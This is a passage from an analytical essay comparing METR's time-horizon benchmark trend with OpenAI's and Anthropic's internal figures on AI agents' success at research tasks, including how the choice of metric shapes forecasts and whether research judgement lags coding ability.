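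METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are mostly new to the code they work on, and its own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks from METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a job that METR would count as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Combined with 15% impossible tasks, this factor of 10 would bring the total to 50, more than the whole ratio. Nobody has measured either effect at OpenAI. Both would produce a fixed delay as long as the share of impossible tasks and the advantage of experience stayed the same.

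Measuring in minutes may also exaggerate the gap in ability. Both internal horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length. If the companies' tasks follow the same pattern, going from 12 minutes to 30 would take little improvement, which would leave 3.7 doublings instead of five to reach OpenAI's matching benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours.

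The internal figures are still just as useful to an employer. A manager deciding which jobs to give an agent needs to know its success rate on the company's own tasks, including the badly specified ones, and METR's time horizon in hours is a poor substitute.

### OpenAI's figures drawn several ways

OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. There are at least four ways to express this change. Here, log-odds means the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures.

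| Measure of improvement | Two to four hours | Four to eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in success rate | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Gain in percentage points | 23 | 22 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| Fall in failure rate | 30% | 25% |

The agents improved more on the longer tasks by the first and third measures, about equally on both by the second, and more on the shorter tasks by the fourth. The choice of measure also affects forecasts. If the change for the shorter tasks repeated over the next seven months, the success rate would reach 92% by doubling, 69% by adding 23 points, and 71% by adding 1.05 to the log-odds. Another doubling after that would give 184%.

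Log-odds are the best choice here because they can't lead to a success rate above 100% and they allow a comparison with METR's trend. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the two gains equal 1.7 and 2.1 doublings of the time horizon. Over seven months, that is a doubling every 4.0 or 3.3 months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's trend. On this calculation, OpenAI's real work is improving at the same pace as the benchmark, and the gap between them is a fixed delay.

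This seems to contradict Naam's finding that the gap is widening. Much of the conflict comes from his use of the 80% horizon, which depends heavily on how steeply success falls with task length. Placing OpenAI's two bands at their midpoints on a log axis (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives an estimate of that slope. The log-odds of success fell by 0.69 per doubling of task length in March and by 0.46 in October. The first two rows of the table use these separate slopes, and the last two use their average for both months.

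| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, separate slopes | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% success, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 50% success, same slope | 37 min | 150 min | 3.5 months |
| 80% success, same slope | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved, but with the same slope, both quadrupled. Yet changing each of OpenAI's four percentages by at most 1.5 points would make the two slopes identical. Extending the second row, a forecaster would expect 80% success on month-long tasks in 2041; extending the last row moves that to early 2029.

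Two bands can't settle this, especially since both 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in either band. Results for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be much better evidence, because they would show directly whether agents had become more reliable on short jobs. METR's finding that using one slope for all models gives the best predictions supports the last two rows, but it is based on METR's tasks.

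The tasks also changed between March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that better models may not account for the whole rise, because staff may have given the agents different work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. The bias could also go the other way if researchers who trusted the new models gave them harder work.

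Success rates differed enough between kinds of task that a change in the mix could affect the average. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, 43% of all tasks would have had to shift from writing that code to watching training runs to raise the average success rate by 23 points. A shift that large within one band of task lengths seems unlikely in seven months, though a smaller one could easily distort the growth rate.

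Anthropic's figures for real work show much faster growth. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The increase is at least 3.5 in log-odds over six months, more than three times OpenAI's gain for the shorter tasks. But Anthropic measures the share of all its work that Claude leads, which can jump when staff change their habits even if Claude's success rate stays the same. Anthropic also relies partly on ratings generated by Claude.

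### Tasks that need judgement

Both the constant-factor reply and Naam's criticism involve work whose length people can estimate and whose success they can check. Much of research, such as deciding which question to study, is harder to score. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite and tried some that depend on judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

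Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, METR's time horizon for tasks with checkable answers kept growing exponentially.

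These results show a gap in level, but a count of zero useful designs gives almost no information about slope. A model that produces a useful design once in 100 attempts and one that does so once in 10,000 would probably both score zero in a small trial.

METR graded the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The staff still found no design useful, so a design must be able to clear the bar without being useful. The higher grades do show that judgement has improved along with coding.

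The grades don't show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding, because they rank the models without measuring the distance between them. With METR's 3.6-month doubling time and typical slope, a year of progress adds 2.0 to the log-odds of success on a task, enough to raise a success rate from 27% to 73%. Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it could easily be a change of that size, which would fit judgement trailing coding by a fixed delay. It could also be half as large, which would fit a growing delay. Even if the grades did measure distance, two dates would be too few to test for a bend in the trend.

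OpenAI's staff gave a similarly mixed account in interviews. They complained about the agents' research judgement and said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI examined had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect coding and judgement to improve at different rates. If companies get most of their gains by training on answers a computer can check, coding should pull further ahead. If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over, judgement could improve at the same pace, some distance behind. To test which is happening, METR could have the same staff score designs by several generations of models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and designs by people with different amounts of experience. The human designs would give the scale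 some fixed points, and repeated scoring would show how much the judges disagree. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.
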